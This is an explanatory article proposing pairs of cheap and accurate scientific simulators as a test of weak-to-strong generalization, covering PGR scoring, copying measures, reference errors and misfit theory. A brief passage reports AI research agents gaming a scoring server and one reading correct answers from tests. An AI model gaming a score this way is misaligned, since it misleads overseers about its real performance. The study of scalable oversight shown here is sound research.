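# Low- and High-Fidelity Scientific Simulators as a Test of Weak-to-Strong Generalization

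## Weak supervisors, strong students and simulators of different accuracy

In weak-to-strong generalization, a machine learning model (the student) learns only from the answers of a weaker source (the supervisor) but becomes more accurate than that source. AI safety researchers study this effect because people may have to train AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Most of their experiments use language models as both student and supervisor. Scientific simulators, programs that use equations to compute how a physical system behaves, offer another way to study the effect. A fast, inaccurate simulator labels the student's training data, and a slow, accurate one computes the correct answers, which the student never receives.

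Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, built a small case of this kind with the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of a moving fluid:

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at position $x$ and time $t$, and $\nu$ is its viscosity. The subscripts stand for derivatives: $u_t$ is the rate at which the velocity changes in time, $u_x$ the rate at which it changes along the line, and $u_{xx}$ the rate at which $u_x$ changes along the line. The second term describes how each bit of fluid moves at its own speed, so fast fluid catches up with the slow fluid ahead of it and a smooth wave steepens into a shock, a sudden jump in velocity. Both simulators store the velocity at 60 points and move it forward one time step at a time. The equations for each step use the speed at the end of the step, which isn't known yet, so the program first solves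 them using the speeds from the start of the step as a guess. It can then use the result as a better guess and solve them again. The high-fidelity simulator repeats this until the remaining mismatch falls below $10^{-5}$. The low-fidelity simulator solves the equations only once per step, and after a shock has formed it sends the shock along the wrong path.

Koehler and Thuerey then trained a neural network of about 27,000 parameters to predict the next state of the fluid from the current one. All 500 training samples came from the early part of the low-fidelity simulation, when the wave is still smooth. To test the network, they applied it to its own output for 20 steps and used the high-fidelity simulator only to score the results. For part of that run, the network matched the high-fidelity shock more closely than the low-fidelity simulator did.

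### A small model in place of the human

Koehler and Thuerey were writing for people who simulate physics, but the same design had appeared two years earlier in AI safety, with language models in place of the solvers. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so they could not reliably label it for training.

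Nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on in December 2023. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The procedure has three steps.

1. Make the supervisor: fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for some task, then use it to label fresh examples. Those labels include its mistakes.
2. Train the student: fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels.
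3. Train the ceiling: fine-tune the same large model on true labels, to find out how well it does with perfect supervision.

The main score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is a performance on the same test examples, marked against true labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as if every label had been correct. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative value. (The formula suits scores such as accuracy, where higher is better; a simulator's numerical output needs a measure of error.)

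The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, though by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% by adding a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the label. Without this loss, the median for the smallest supervisor and the largest student was only about 25%. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

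On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer, where plain fine-tuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is a core step of human-feedback training, which makes it the task closest to the original worry. Burns and colleagues concluded that human-feedback training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

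Later work has raised PGR on small models but has not settled whether the methods generalize to other tasks and models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. One of the agents' methods gave no statistically significant gain when tested on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

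### Where a simulator's errors come from

A simulator's errors mostly come from shortcuts a programmer took on purpose, whereas nobody chose the mistakes a small language model makes, and it is hard to describe what those mistakes have in common.

*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) treats a simulator as a function that uses computation to turn an input, such as the shape of a wing, into an output, such as its lift. Fidelity is the accuracy of that output. The survey calls a model high-fidelity if it is accurate enough for the task at hand, and low-fidelity if it estimates the same output less accurately and usually with less computation. The labels are relative. In the studies collected in *Review of multi-fidelity models* (Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, 2016), the equations for flow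 without viscosity are sometimes the high-fidelity model and sometimes the low-fidelity one. The fidelity gap is the difference between the two simulators' outputs on the same input.

One way to reduce the compute a simulator needs is to leave out some of the physics. For example, a calculation of where a badminton shuttlecock will land that ignores the air will always put the spot much too far away. Simulations of turbulent flow leave out different amounts of detail. Direct numerical simulation resolves even the smallest eddies, large eddy simulation leaves out the small ones, and the Reynolds-averaged equations keep only an average over time. Similarly, climate models that need little compute include a limited number of atmospheric effects, while those that need more couple a full atmosphere to an ocean.

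Even with all the physics included, a computer stores a fluid's values only at points on a grid, and whatever happens between those points is lost. A weather map with one temperature for each 30-kilometre square gives a valley and a ridge in the same square the same temperature. Simulators also divide time into steps, which causes similar errors. A driver who reads the speedometer once every ten minutes, and multiplies each speed by the ten minutes that follow to get the distance, will underestimate it if the car is speeding up.

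Linearization replaces a curve with a straight line. For example, a runner might predict a marathon time by timing the first kilometre and multiplying by 42. That pace is a good estimate for the second kilometre but a poor one for the fortieth, because tiredness does not build up at a steady rate. Engineers linearize their equations by dropping the nonlinear terms, which Peherstorfer and colleagues note is common in aerodynamic and structural analysis.

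Then there are programs that reach an answer by repeated correction and stop too soon, as the cheap Burgers simulator does. An old recipe for square roots works in this way. To find $\sqrt{a}$, take a guess $x$, replace it with the average of $x$ and $a/x$, and repeat. For $a = 2$ and a first guess of 1, the recipe gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. A program that always starts from 1 and always stops after one correction will output $(1+a)/2$, and its error is

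$$\frac{1+a}{2} - \sqrt{a} = \frac{(\sqrt{a}-1)^2}{2}$$

This error is systematic, meaning that the same input always produces the same error. It is zero at $a = 1$, grows as $a$ moves away from 1 in either direction, and is never negative. For $a = 9$ the program outputs 5 instead of 3 every time, so averaging repeated runs doesn't help. Koehler and Thuerey found the same kind of error in the standard schemes they analysed. The size of each scheme's error depends, in a well-defined way, on how rapidly the solution varies in space.

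Some pairs of simulators lack this property. Fernández-Godino and colleagues mention one study in which the two fidelities differ only in the number of random samples the program averages. A student with enough labels from the low-fidelity version could beat it just by smoothing out the noise, which would be a much less interesting result.

### Copying the errors or going past them

The square-root program can also serve as a supervisor. Suppose it labels numbers between 0.9 and 1.1, and two students learn from the labels. The first student can only fit straight lines. It learns $(1+a)/2$, which is the supervisor's own formula, and outputs 5 for the root of 9. The second student can only fit powers of $a$. Its best match to the labels is very nearly $a^{0.5}$, so it outputs about 3 for the root of 9, although only the label at $a = 1$ was exactly right.

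Over the training range the two students never differ by more than about 0.0013. They differ in inductive bias, the tendency, set by a model's structure and training, to learn some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. The example is rigged, because restricting the second student to powers of $a$ already supplied most of the answer. When a real student beats its supervisor, its design may also have supplied much of the answer, and the result should be checked for this.

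Burns and colleagues give reasons to expect either outcome with language models. Training on weak labels trains the student to imitate the supervisor, errors included, and with unlimited data a student that fit the labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Imitation is most worrying when the errors are systematic and easy to learn. A superhuman model might then learn to output what a human would say instead of its own best prediction. But a large pretrained model may already represent the task well. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task is wanted, and the student can do it better than the supervisor.

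The labels alone are not enough to tell which of these has happened. Ranking the two square-root students requires knowing that the root of 9 is 3. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that true labels will not exist for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate. If a student disagrees with its human supervisor on such work, the supervisor may have no way to find out whether the student is right.

With a pair of simulators, it is possible to find out, because the equations have a solution whether or not anyone has computed it, and there is a known way to get closer to it. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on flow simulation hosted by NASA, the errors from the grid and the time step should shrink towards zero as both are refined, apart from rounding error. Anyone who doubts the reference can refine it again and check whether the answer changes.

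Refining the grid does not add missing physics, however. On a finer grid, a simulation without viscosity only gets closer to the exact behaviour of an idealized fluid, whereas real fluids have viscosity. Fernández-Godino and colleagues rank laboratory experiments above any simulation. In the Burgers case, the reference uses the same 60 points and the same basic scheme as the low-fidelity simulator, so comparing them can reveal only the error from stopping the correction loop early. It cannot show the error caused by the grid, because both programs share it. For a simpler equation, in which a pattern moves at constant speed, Koehler and Thuerey could score against an exact formula.

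Simulators also make it easier to keep correct answers out of the student's earlier training. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained questions similar to those in at least one of their science tasks, so their student may have seen correct answers before it was trained on weak labels. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on a low-fidelity simulator's output has had no such exposure. The simulator also computes its labels from equations, whereas the small language models used as supervisors first had to learn their task from true labels.

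Leaks can also come through the researchers themselves. Burns and colleagues checked students against true labels many times while developing their methods, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Wen and colleagues removed the true labels from their agents' workspace but let the agents submit predictions to a scoring server without limit, and found that unlimited submissions made gaming of the score worse. Anthropic reports that on a coding task, one agent ran the code under review against some tests and read off the right answers. The researchers disqualified such entries.

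The methods that Peherstorfer and colleagues survey use the low-fidelity model for speed and return to the high-fidelity one to keep the result accurate. Engineers will have to give up this practice in a weak-to-strong test. If the high-fidelity simulator is used to correct some of the labels or to choose the best of several students, the score no longer measures what the student could learn from the low-fidelity labels alone.

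## How the test is built and scored

In a weak-to-strong test, the high-fidelity simulator provides the labels for the strong ceiling and the answers used to score every model at the end. The test has six steps.

1. Choose two simulators that accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of output at different fidelity.
2. Draw inputs, such as starting states of a fluid, and divide them into sets for training, validation (checking progress during training) and testing.
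3. Run the low-fidelity simulator on the training and validation inputs to get the student's labels.
4. Train the student on these labels.
5. Train the ceiling, an identical network that gets the same training inputs but labels from the high-fidelity simulator.
6. Run the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the test inputs, and measure how far each one is from the hidden reference, which is the high-fidelity simulator's output.

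### Choosing the simulators and the inputs

Simplifying the physics or stopping the numerical work early produces a substitute for a simulation that needs less compute. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026), a dissertation that includes the Burgers experiment, lists another way, which is to fit a model to examples of the simulation's output. A fitted model makes a poor supervisor for this test because it would first have to learn from the better simulator, and its errors would be as hard to describe as a small language model's.

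Cutting short the numerical work in the low-fidelity simulator gives the cleanest pair of simulators, because the fidelity gap then has a single known cause. The two Burgers simulators are an example.

Simplified physics makes the result harder to interpret. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija et al., 2025) uses two pendulum simulators, one with only the basic dynamics and one that adds friction and air resistance. A student that learns only from the basic simulator sees pendulums that never slow down because of friction or air resistance. If its predictions included this slowing anyway, it must have known about these effects beforehand or been right by luck.

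Each run in the Burgers experiment starts from a single smooth wave with a random position and an added constant speed. The low-fidelity simulator moves this wave forward in time, and each pair of consecutive states gives one input and one label. It is important that the later inputs also come from this simulator, because snapshots from a high-fidelity run would expose the student to correct shocks even if every label were low-fidelity.

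### Keeping the answer out of training

Early stopping, which means ending training when performance on held-out examples stops improving, is the most tempting way to let the true answers leak into training. A student often learns the task first and its supervisor's mistakes later. Researchers who track the student's score against the true answers can stop when that score peaks, but they have then used those answers to choose the student.

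Burns and colleagues found that on the language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the true labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to the weak labels. On reward modelling the gain was about 5 points. They treat using the true labels this way as cheating, and their actual runs on the language tasks stopped according to agreement with held-out weak labels. The same rule works for simulators, though it somewhat favours students that copy the weak labels.

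Every other setting needs the same treatment, including the learning rate and the network design. If researchers tune the ceiling network on high-fidelity labels and then reuse its settings for the student, those labels have influenced the student. They can avoid this by choosing the settings with low-fidelity labels and using them for both networks. But the ceiling may then perform worse than it could, which raises the PGR of a student that beat its supervisor. Researchers can measure this effect by also tuning a ceiling separately, as long as they don't use its settings for the student.

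Some training methods also penalize a network for outputs that violate an equation. A penalty based on the full equation would leak the answer, because it would give the student information for correcting its supervisor. At each step, the low-fidelity Burgers simulator solves a simplified equation, with the fluid's speed fixed at its old value. A penalty based on that equation contains only the supervisor's own approximation. Koehler and Thuerey prove that for linear equations, and training data with a single wavelength, such a penalty leads to exactly the same student as the labels do. With several wavelengths, the two methods can give different students, but the information still comes from the low-fidelity simulator.

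Researchers can also leak the answer after training, by choosing what to report. To understand when a student beats its supervisor, Koehler and Thuerey suggest searching for the inputs, error measures and run lengths for which it does. This seems a good approach, but the search relies on the reference, so anything it finds needs to be tested on fresh inputs.

### PGR for numerical errors

With errors in place of accuracy scores, the terms of the PGR formula change places:

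$$\text{PGR} = \frac{E_{\text{supervisor}} - E_{\text{student}}}{E_{\text{supervisor}} - E_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

Suppose the supervisor's error is 1.0, the student's is 0.7 and the ceiling's is 0.2. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{1.0 - 0.7}{1.0 - 0.2} = 0.375$$

and the student has closed a little over a third of the gap.

The result depends on how the researchers define the error. A common choice is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference across all points. Koehler and Thuerey test their networks with a normalized version of it. If the errors in the example are root mean squares, leaving out the square root changes them to 1.0, 0.49 and 0.04 and raises the PGR to 0.53. Researchers should choose the measure before they see any scores, because it can change the PGR even when the models and their outputs stay the same.

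PGR also becomes unstable when the ceiling is only slightly better than the supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the ceiling's is 0.9, a change of 0.05 in the student's error changes PGR by 0.5. The ceiling may also be worse than the supervisor if the network is too small or has too few examples. If the errors are 0.1 for the supervisor, 0.2 for the ceiling and 0.25 for the student, PGR is 1.5, although the student is the worst of the three. It is therefore better to report all three errors alongside PGR.

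A single training run can do well by chance, so Koehler and Thuerey trained their Burgers network from 30 different sets of random starting weights. For the advection equation, which describes a pattern moving at constant speed, they repeated each experiment 12 times and reported the median.

### Measuring how much the student copies

A PGR of 0.375 leaves it unclear where the student's remaining error comes from. Here are two students that would both get this score with the same ceiling:

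| Test point | Supervisor's error | Student A's error | Student B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Both students have a root-mean-square error of 0.7. Student A makes a smaller version of its supervisor's error at every point. Student B errs in the same direction as the supervisor half the time and in the opposite direction the other half, so its errors are uncorrelated with the supervisor's.

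Linear regression can tell the two apart. Let $w_i$ be the supervisor's error at test point $i$ and $s_i$ the student's, both measured as output minus reference. Then split the student's error into a multiple of the supervisor's error and a remainder $r_i$:

$$s_i = \beta\, w_i + r_i, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This choice of $\beta$ makes the remainder as small as possible. A coefficient of 1 means the student copies the supervisor's error in full, and 0 means it copies none. Student A has a coefficient of $2.8/4 = 0.7$, and student B has 0. The method is ordinary least-squares regression, not a published benchmark for weak-to-strong generalization.

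The size of the student's error splits in the same way:

$$E_{\text{student}}^2 = \beta^2 E_{\text{supervisor}}^2 + R^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the remainder. An error of 0.7 can be pure copying ($\beta = 0.7$, $R = 0$), entirely unrelated ($\beta = 0$, $R = 0.7$) or a mixture, such as $\beta = 0.5$ with $R \approx 0.49$.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Burns and colleagues count how often the student gives the same answer as its supervisor, both overall and on the examples the supervisor got wrong. Counting matches would not work for simulator outputs, because they are long lists of decimals that practically never match exactly.

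The coefficient also helps researchers decide what to try next. More training data might improve student B, as might averaging several networks if each makes different mistakes. More labels from the same supervisor would probably not help student A, and could make it copy the supervisor more exactly.

A coefficient above 0 does not prove copying, however. In the Burgers experiment, the low-fidelity simulator's single-step error is largest when the shock forms. A sudden jump is also hard for a small network, so a network not trained on the supervisor's labels might make errors in the same place and direction. The ceiling is not trained on those labels, so its coefficient can serve as a baseline. If the ceiling has a coefficient of 0.2 and the student has 0.7, only the difference of 0.5 is evidence of copying.

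### Same inputs, new inputs and longer runs

Koehler and Thuerey score their networks with the superiority ratio:

$$\xi^{[t]} = \frac{\text{student's error after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{supervisor's error after } t \text{ steps}}$$

The student and its supervisor start from the same states, and both errors are measured against the hidden reference. The student's error is then divided by the supervisor's, so a ratio below 1 means the student is more accurate. For example, if the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the student's is 0.7, the ratio is 0.7.

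The ratio is easier to compute than PGR because it needs no ceiling, but it is also less informative. A student with a ratio of 0.7 has a PGR of 0.375 if the ceiling's ratio is 0.2. If the ceiling's ratio is 0.65, the same student has a PGR of 0.86, and the network would have done only slightly better with perfect labels.

The ratio also depends on the test inputs and the number of steps. A full test should report at least three conditions separately.

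- **The same kind of inputs, one step.** Training has pushed the student to match its supervisor on exactly these inputs, so Koehler and Thuerey expect a ratio of at least 1. A much higher value suggests that the student hasn't learned its labels properly.
- **New inputs, one step.** The test states differ from the training states, for example by containing shorter waves. If the student beats its supervisor here, Koehler and Thuerey call this state-space superiority.
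- **Longer rollouts.** In a rollout, a model applies itself repeatedly to its own output, so its errors can build up or partly cancel. If the student is no better after one step but overtakes its supervisor later, they call this autoregressive superiority.

The advection experiments test the last two conditions separately. The networks train on a wave that fits exactly once into the domain. One test starts from the same kind of wave and runs for 50 steps, while another starts from mixtures of up to five wavelengths.

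For the Burgers equation, it is harder to tell whether a network handles new states well or accumulates errors slowly. Köhler warns that people often confuse the two, because a long rollout tends to carry a network into states absent from its training data. The Burgers network trained on smooth waves, and its 20-step rollout took it into shocks, so either explanation, or both, could account for its success. Researchers could check by giving late states from the reference run to both the student and the supervisor and scoring a single step, which would test them on new states before errors had time to build up.

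### Noise, gap size and student size

Random errors are much easier for a student to overcome than systematic ones because averaging reduces them. If a student effectively averages 100 labels with independent random errors of size 1.0, the remaining error is about 0.1. Researchers can find out how much averaging alone could achieve by training another student on labels with random errors of the same size as the supervisor's.

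One way to make such labels is to start from the high-fidelity ones and add the supervisor's error for each input, with its sign flipped at random. Shuffling the errors between inputs would not always be enough, because the square-root program's errors are never negative and the shuffled labels would still be too high on average. In a similar control, Burns and colleagues flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the small model's. Their students could become much more accurate than these labels. If a student does nearly as well with a simulator's systematic errors as with random ones, the systematic errors do little extra harm.

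The size of the fidelity gap should vary too. This is easy to arrange with simulators that work by repeated correction. For the root of 9, the square-root recipe starting from 1 gives 5 after one correction, 3.4 after two and about 3.02 after three, so the same program can serve as a supervisor with an error of 2, 0.4 or about 0.02. Koehler and Thuerey suspect that a supervisor has to be "sufficiently inaccurate" before a student can beat it by much, and they leave open how well the effect holds up with moderately accurate supervisors. It may weaken because the student network makes errors of its own. Once these are larger than the supervisor's, the student would be less accurate than the supervisor even if it copied none of the supervisor's errors.

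Koehler and Thuerey compare five kinds of student network, all with between 27,000 and 33,000 parameters, which is a fair way to compare designs. A weak-to-strong test also needs one design at many sizes, with a separate ceiling for each size, because the original worry is about students that become more capable while their supervisor stays the same.

Making a network bigger can also change its inductive bias. In a typical convolutional network, each layer combines every grid point with its immediate neighbours, so adding a layer lets the output depend on points one step further away. Adding filters to each layer makes the network bigger without extending this range.

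No published study appears to run the whole protocol. Koehler and Thuerey come closest, with a low-fidelity supervisor, a hidden reference, new inputs and longer rollouts. For students with only one or two parameters, they also vary the size of the gap and work out what training on exact solutions would give. But their main experiments, which use neural networks, include no ceiling, no control with random errors and no range of student sizes.

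### Designs that also train on correct answers

Methods that combine data from both simulators, known as multi-fidelity learning, are far more common. Treven and colleagues use the low-fidelity simulator as a prior, which describes how the system might behave before any data arrive. For the pendulum, their method runs the low-fidelity simulator with many plausible values for the mass and length, and adds a smooth random correction to each result to account for physics the simulator lacks. The network trains on high-fidelity data, staying close to the prior where it has few examples and moving away from it as it gets more.

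In tests on four simulated systems, the method predicted well with little data and matched the best alternatives when data were plentiful. The random correction improved the method's results on the pendulum but made no clear difference on the other three systems.

However, this student is given correct answers, so the experiment measures how many high-fidelity examples a low-fidelity simulator can replace. It cannot show whether a student would have detected the simulator's mistakes without those answers. The hybrid methods that Köhler describes have the same limitation. They keep a coarse solver and train a network on the difference between its output and the correct output, so they also need correct answers.

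Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, use several simulators to search for conditions in which a controller, such as one for a self-driving car, breaks a safety rule. They assume that the safety score in a higher-fidelity simulator equals a constant times the score in a lower-fidelity one, plus a gap. The method estimates this relation from runs in both simulators, then picks the next run by how much information it offers for the computation it takes. The constant looks similar to the copying coefficient, but it links two simulators, and no student has to learn from the lower-fidelity one alone. Because the aim is to find failures with little computation, it makes sense to use the high-fidelity simulator whenever the information it adds justifies the extra computation.

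### When the reference is wrong

One objection to the test is that the reference it treats as the truth is also a simulator's output. Koehler and Thuerey point out that a flawed reference can penalize a student that is more accurate than the reference. Suppose the correct answer is 10, the reference gives 9 and the supervisor gives 8. A student that outputs 10 has a measured error of 1, the same as its supervisor's. In the extreme case, the reference is the same simulator that labelled the student's training data, so the supervisor's measured error is zero and any improvement on it counts as a mistake.

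A flawed reference can also make a student look too good. Koehler and Thuerey give formulas for the Poisson equation, $-u_{xx} = f$, which describes, for example, the electric potential $u$ that a charge distribution $f$ produces. Their low-fidelity solver corrects its answer repeatedly but stops before it converges. The student can adjust only one number, which multiplies the converged answer on the same grid.

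Suppose the solver stops after two corrections, and the student trains on a wave with four grid points per wavelength. Two corrections happen to be enough to reach the fully corrected grid solution for this wave, so the student learns to give the fully corrected solution for every wave. The test wave has five grid points per wavelength, and the formulas give it a height of 0.724 in the fully corrected grid solution and 0.633 in the exact solution of the equation.

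| Model | Height of the wave | Error against the grid solution | Error against the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.655 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| Student | 0.724 | 0 | 0.090 |

The student has no error when scored against the grid solution, but more than four times its supervisor's error when scored against the exact solution. The supervisor's two errors nearly cancel, because the coarse grid makes the wave too high and stopping early makes it lower. The student removed only the error from stopping early, so nothing offsets its error from the coarse grid.

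A convergence check would have revealed this problem. Doubling the number of grid points lowers the grid solution for the same wave from 0.724 to 0.655, and a second doubling lowers it to 0.638. The first change is as large as the fidelity gap of 0.069, so the original grid was too coarse to serve as a reference.

For some equations, researchers can avoid the problem by using an exact solution, as Koehler and Thuerey do for advection. They can also work backwards by choosing a potential $u$, calculating the charge $f$ that would produce it, and giving only $f$ to the simulators. But equations with known solutions tend to be simple, and a student that beats its supervisor on them may not do so on turbulence.

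Where no exact solution exists, the reference only has to be much more accurate than the models being tested. If its root-mean-square error is at most $e$, each model's measured error is within $e$ of its true error. In the earlier example, the supervisor's measured error is 1.0 and the student's is 0.7. With $e = 0.05$, the true superiority ratio is between 0.62 and 0.79, so the student is better. With $e = 0.2$, it could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.13, so the student could be better or worse. For these two measured errors, the student is certain to be better if $e$ is below 0.15.

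Error in the reference also distorts the copying coefficient, because it enters both the student's measured error and the supervisor's and makes the two look related even if they are not. If the true errors are unrelated to each other and to the reference's error, and the reference's error is half the size of the supervisor's, the measured coefficient will be 0.2 instead of 0. If the reference's error is a tenth of the size, the coefficient will be about 0.01.

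## What theory predicts when the labels are systematically wrong

In theory, a flexible student with enough labels from a deterministic simulator becomes a copy of that simulator. Suppose training minimizes the squared difference between the student's output $s(x)$ and the label $y$ for each input $x$. If the labels for an input vary around an average $m(x)$, the expected squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(s(x)-m(x)\big)^2 + \text{variance of } y$$

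The student's output affects only the first term, which is smallest when the student outputs the average label. With unlimited data, a student that can output any value at any input will therefore learn the average label everywhere.

Suppose a noisy supervisor gives the square root of 9 as 5 half the time and as 1 the other half. Every label is wrong by 2, but the average is 3, so the student learns the correct answer. The square-root program always outputs 5 for 9, so a student trained on it learns 5.

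A student may not need many labels to become a copy of its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are both linear functions of the same $p$ variables. Once the student has $p$ labels, it matches the supervisor exactly, just as two points determine a straight line.

The argument relies on four conditions, and a student can beat a deterministic supervisor only if at least one of them fails:

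- The student can represent the supervisor's error.
- It has enough labels, and trains until it fits them.
- Training has no regularization, meaning nothing that favours simpler or smaller solutions over a closer fit.
- The test inputs come from the same range as the training inputs.

### Two errors of the same size

A small example shows how much depends on the student. The inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the correct output is $x$ itself. Two supervisors make different systematic errors:

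$$g_A(x) = x + 0.3\,x, \qquad g_B(x) = x + 0.458\left(\frac{5x^3-3x}{2}\right)$$

The mean square of $x$ on this interval is 1/3, and that of the cubic in brackets is 1/7. The factors 0.3 and 0.458 therefore give each supervisor a mean-square error of 0.03, or a root-mean-square error of 0.173.

One student can learn only straight lines. Supervisor A's labels lie on the line $1.3x$, so the student copies them exactly. With supervisor B, the slope that the error adds to the student's line is proportional to the average of $x$ times the cubic. The averages of $x^4$ and $x^2$ are 1/5 and 1/3, so this is

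$$\frac{5\cdot\tfrac15 - 3\cdot\tfrac13}{2} = 0$$

The cubic also averages to zero, so it doesn't shift the line up or down. The student learns the correct answer, $x$. Another student, which can learn any polynomial up to $x^3$, copies both supervisors exactly.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Straight-line student's error | Cubic student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
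| B | 0.173 | 0 | 0.173 |

These outcomes depend on whether the student can represent the supervisor's error, not on the size of the error, and here the more flexible student does worse.

Early stopping can help the cubic student. Suppose it learns one coefficient for $x$ and one for the cubic in brackets, starting both from zero and training on supervisor B's labels in very small steps. The coefficient of $x$ grows faster because $x$ has the larger mean square. When the student has learned 90% of the correct slope, it has learned only 63% of the supervisor's error. If training stops there, the student's error is 0.123, and further training would raise it back to 0.173.

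Regularization can remove even an error that the student can represent. If training adds a penalty of 0.1 times the slope squared, the straight-line student shrinks supervisor A's slope from 1.3 to exactly 1. But this works only by luck, because A's slope happens to be too steep. If the supervisor instead outputs $0.7x$, an equally large error, the same penalty shrinks the slope to 0.54 and raises the error from 0.173 to 0.266. One can't tell from the labels alone whether the slope is too steep or too shallow.

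A student can do better or worse than its supervisor on inputs outside its training range. The square-root student that could only learn powers did far better than its supervisor at 9, well outside that range. But if the straight-line student trains on supervisor B's labels only between 0 and 1, the cubic no longer cancels out, and the student learns approximately $1.34x - 0.23$. Its error between 0 and 1 is 0.115, still lower than its supervisor's, but its error between −1 and 0 is 0.413, more than twice the supervisor's.

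### Why disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. They call this disagreement the misfit.

Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the supervisor and $s$ the trained student, and let $D(u,v)$ be the mean-square difference between two functions over the inputs. The result needs three assumptions:

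- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.
- The truth is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels.

Then

$$D(s,f) \le D(g,f) - D(s,g)$$

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The proof takes a small step from the student towards the truth. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the function $s + t(f-s)$ is a weighted average of the student and the truth, so it is in the set. It can't be closer to the labels than $s$, because $s$ is the closest function. Expanding the square gives

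$$t^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big] + 2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(s-g)\big] \ge 0$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)] \ge 0$. The supervisor's error is therefore

$$D(g,f) = D(s,f) + D(s,g) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(s-g)\big] \ge D(s,f) + D(s,g)$$

which is the result.

The proof puts no restriction on the supervisor, so it covers a deterministic simulator as well as a noisy one. In the polynomial example, the straight-line student has a misfit of 0.03 with supervisor B and improves by exactly 0.03. The misfit and the improvement are both zero in the other three cases.

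The result also means that such a student can't be worse than its supervisor on the kind of inputs it trained on, so its superiority ratio there is at most 1. Koehler and Thuerey expected the opposite for their networks, a ratio of at least 1 after one step. Both bounds allow a ratio of exactly 1, which is what a student gets if it copies its supervisor perfectly. A real network trained on limited data also makes errors of its own, which push the ratio above 1.

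The convexity assumption holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. It generally fails when training adjusts every layer, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually requires a bigger network. Charikar and colleagues report experiments suggesting that the result still roughly holds for some non-convex sets. They also prove a version that allows for limited data and a true function that is close to the student's set but not in it. This version adds error terms that shrink as the number of labels grows and the true function gets closer to the set.

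In one test, Charikar and colleagues used small language models for molecules to supervise a much larger one on predicting chemical properties such as solubility. The students' improvement over the supervisor was close to their misfit. For lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error correctly identified the best of eight students. The subtraction gave 0.90 for that student, but its actual error was 1.07. The error could not have exceeded 0.90 if the theorem's assumptions had held exactly, so they held only approximately.

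### The same labels with a different truth

Researchers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but it is evidence that a student has improved only if the truth is in the student's set.

Suppose instead that supervisor B's curve in the polynomial example is the truth. The labels haven't changed, so the straight-line student still learns $x$ and still has a misfit of 0.03, but that misfit is now its error because the student has removed part of the correct answer. Neither the labels nor the student's output would distinguish this case from the earlier one.

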